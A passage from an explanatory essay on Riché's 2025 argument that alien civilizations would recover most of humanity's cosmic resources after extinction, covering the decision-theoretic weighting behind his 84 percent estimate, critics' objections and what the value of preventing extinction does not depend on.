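In 2025 Riché tried to quantify both parts of the argument. He published one of his essays during Existential Choices Debate Week, an online event about whether it is better to prevent extinction or to improve the future if we survive.

The Civ-Saturation Hypothesis is that if we don't expand, other civilizations will claim most of the resources we would have used. The Civ-Similarity Hypothesis is that they would create about as much value per unit of resources as a civilization from Earth. Together these make up the Existence Neutrality Hypothesis, which implies that whether Earth produces a spacefaring civilization matters much less than how good that civilization would be.

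Riché guesses, from the principle of mediocrity and his sequence of contests, that other civilizations would create 95 to 99 percent as much value per unit as ours, but he uses 90 percent to be cautious. With a recovered share of 84 percent, about 76 percent (0.84 × 0.9) of the value expected from Earth's civilization would still be created if humanity went extinct. Preventing nuclear war or an engineered pandemic would therefore have about a quarter of the long-term value it would have in a universe with no other civilizations. Making sure AI has good goals would keep all of its value, so Riché would shift effort towards that.

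A reduction to a quarter is large, but it may not determine anyone's priorities, because one project can easily be ten times as likely to succeed as another that costs the same. A participant in the debate week thought the argument could lower the value of preventing extinction by a factor of ten at most, and Riché agreed.

The same participant doubted that we can treat our own future as average while also trying to change it. If people on Earth could raise the value of their future or let it fall, it isn't clear which value we should expect from the average alien civilization. For instance, someone who knows that humanity is handling AI unusually badly has a reason to expect alien civilizations to do better.

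### Where the 84 percent comes from

The main estimate in *Other Civilizations Would Recover 84+% of Our Cosmic Resources* (Riché, 2025) is that about 16 percent of the resources humans would have used would go unclaimed without them. Riché got this figure by measuring the area under a curve in a graph from Tristan Cook's 2022 model, which simulates when civilizations appear and how they expand under many different assumptions. His more cautious figure, 36 percent, comes from a 2019 analysis by Finnveden.

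Both figures depend on how we average over possible universes. Someone who considers only the direct effects of their choices should weight each universe by its probability times the resources humans would get there. Humans would get the most in a universe where they are alone, so such universes count heavily. Evidential decision theory treats a choice as evidence about the choices of others who reason alike. In a vast universe, these others include exact copies of us, people elsewhere who have had identical experiences. There are many more copies where civilizations are common, so counting their choices gives those universes far more weight.

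Suppose there are two equally likely universes. In the lonely one, our descendants would get 1 unit of resources and nobody else would ever use it. In the crowded one, they would get only 0.2 units, others would recover 95 percent of that, and there are 100 times as many copies of us. Counting only direct effects, the recovered share is

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.95}{1 + 0.2} \approx 16\%$$

Counting the copies multiplies the crowded universe's weight by 100, and the share becomes

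$$\frac{100 \times 0.2 \times 0.95}{1 + 100 \times 0.2} \approx 90\%$$

Each universe is the same in both calculations. The effect is limited, though, because an exact copy of us must also see an empty sky, and few civilizations in very crowded universes see one.

Riché gives these estimates for the two ways of counting:

| Whose choices count | From Finnveden's analysis | From Cook's model |
|---|---|---|
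| Ours alone | Probably below 1% | Probably below 50% |
| Ours and those of exact copies | 64% | 84% |

He concludes that the saturation hypothesis is mostly wrong for someone who counts only direct effects. If the recovered share is 1 percent and *A* is 0.7, extinction would destroy 99 percent of the value of a human future.

The higher estimates do not require evidential decision theory. The self-indication assumption, a disputed rule for reasoning from one's own existence, also favours crowded universes, because it gives more probability to theories on which more people are in our position. However, exact copies may not exist at all if the universe is finite and its starting conditions could vary continuously.

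Riché argues that people who are unsure about decision theory should still use the higher figure. If we have a billion copies, a 1 percent chance that their choices count gives them ten million times the weight of our own direct effects. But by this reasoning, evidential decision theory would determine the answer even if it were almost certainly wrong. The argument also assumes that the stakes under the two theories can be compared on a common scale. Riché admits that the argument is not fully rigorous.

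He also claims that the result is robust, since spreading belief over a wider range of possible densities usually raises the recovered share. That is true of his method, because adding a small chance of a crowded universe also adds many copies. Ignorance about aliens therefore raises the estimate, so a high figure is poor evidence that anyone has learned much about them.

Earth should stay habitable for another one to two billion years, so if humans die out, another intelligent species might evolve here and settle space instead. In Tremlett's *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025), the philosopher Andreas Mogensen doubted this because he found it plausible that a culture which accumulates technology is unlikely to evolve a second time. In the same discussion, MacAskill put the chance at 1 to 5 percent that an event this century wipes out humans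 and most other mammals and no comparable species ever follows.

Resources may also decay before another civilization arrives, perhaps tens of billions of years later. Stars like the Sun last only about 10 billion years, though smaller ones last much longer. Riché guesses that decay would lower the recovered share from 84 to about 79 percent. He thinks there is an even chance that the resources that matter most are gas, dark matter or dark energy, which decay little or not at all. Nobody knows how to use dark matter or dark energy, so the loss from decay could be larger. With the earlier figures, though, a fall to 79 percent raises the loss from extinction only from 0.41 to 0.45.

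### Whether anyone else would come

Hanson and colleagues have a separate reason to expect other civilizations. Small stars can last for trillions of years, so if their planets can support life, most civilizations should arise far later than ours. But our early date would be typical if expansionist civilizations soon fill space and stop later ones from arising.

Suppose 1,000 civilizations would arise in some region if expansionists fill it, and 100,000 if they don't. If ours is equally likely to be any of them, the chance that it is among the first 1,000 is 100 percent in the first case and 1 percent in the second. Learning that ours came this early would then make the odds that expansionists will fill the region 100 times higher.

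The philosophical critics who doubt that expansionists would be visible also reject this inference. They compare it to the Doomsday argument, which concludes from our early place among all possible humans that humanity will soon die out. Both arguments start from someone who knows the whole history of the stars except their own date. Nobody has been in that position, so it is unclear what odds such a person should start with. If the odds against expansionists start at a million to one, evidence that raises the odds in their favor by a factor of 100 still leaves them at ten thousand to one against.

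The critics also show that choosing a different comparison group reverses the result. If expansionists fill space, nearly all individuals who ever live will belong to their civilizations and live long after our time. Someone who reasons as if they were randomly chosen from all these individuals should then be very surprised to find themselves on a young planet, and should count this as evidence that expansionists don't fill space.

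These criticisms remove one argument for a high recovered share, but they barely weaken Riché's estimate, which rests mostly on counting copies. Cook's model challenges the estimate more directly. When Cook treated us as a random draw from civilizations at our stage, he was about 85 percent confident that no expansionist civilization would ever be within our reach. If others would recover 90 percent of our resources in the remaining cases, the recovered share would be at most 0.15 × 0.9, or 13.5 percent, and extinction would lose at least 0.91. Cook notes that his result would change if we were certain that planets around small, long-lived stars could support advanced life.

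### Whether survival is good at all

An astrobiologist who read Riché's introduction replied that calculating a number doesn't make anyone more certain, and preferred to leave aliens out of decisions about extinction. Another reader answered that leaving them out amounts to assuming they contribute nothing, which is also a guess, and thought instead that nobody is justified in calling any change in extinction risk good or bad overall.

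Riché's wide uncertainty supports this worry. He gives an 80 percent chance that aliens would create between a quarter and twice as much value per unit of resources as Earth's civilization. With a recovered share of 84 percent, extinction would lose 79 percent of the value at the low end and increase it by 68 percent at the high end. His average is near 1 partly because he sees no strong reason to favour either side. The two futures are therefore similar in expectation, but one could still be far better than the other.

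The sign of *H* is uncertain even without aliens. *Questioning the Value of Extinction Risk Reduction*, a team report written for a critical analysis contest, finds it plausible that humans benefit animals overall by reducing the number of wild ones. People who agree that humans reduce this number but reject the idea that most wild animals have bad lives would reach the opposite conclusion. The report also finds that the possibility of very bad futures is a reason to think extinction may be the lesser evil.

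A person can average over all these possibilities and act on the result, however fragile it is. Or they can set aside effects whose direction they cannot estimate and choose on other grounds.

### What does not depend on aliens

The formula also assumes that value grows in proportion to resources. In Tremlett's symposium, MacAskill described a large and happy society that lasts five billion years but never leaves the solar system. About 10²² stars are within reach, so if value were proportional to resources, this society would achieve less than one part in 10²² of what was possible, which he finds hard to believe.

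If most of a civilization's value comes from its first few stars, human extinction could destroy nearly all the value of a human future, since neighbouring civilizations that took over our stars would gain little from them. But if what matters is that flourishing societies exist somewhere, and many already do, one more may add little.

Extinction would also kill all eight billion people alive. Even if aliens arrived a billion years later and used our stars well, that would not help the people who had died. MacAskill offered a rough measure of how much people would pay to prevent this. The US government values a reduction in risk that saves one life on average at about $10 million. At that rate, a reduction of a tenth of a percentage point in the risk of a catastrophe that would kill all Americans is worth more than $1 trillion to the United States alone.

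Christopher Clay, another participant, doubted that the figure reflects what the public wants, since governments spend much more per life on air safety than on preventing disease. Tremlett added that officials designed it for far smaller decisions. Even if the figure is a hundred times too high, the same reduction in risk would be worth more than $10 billion, whatever the recovered share is.
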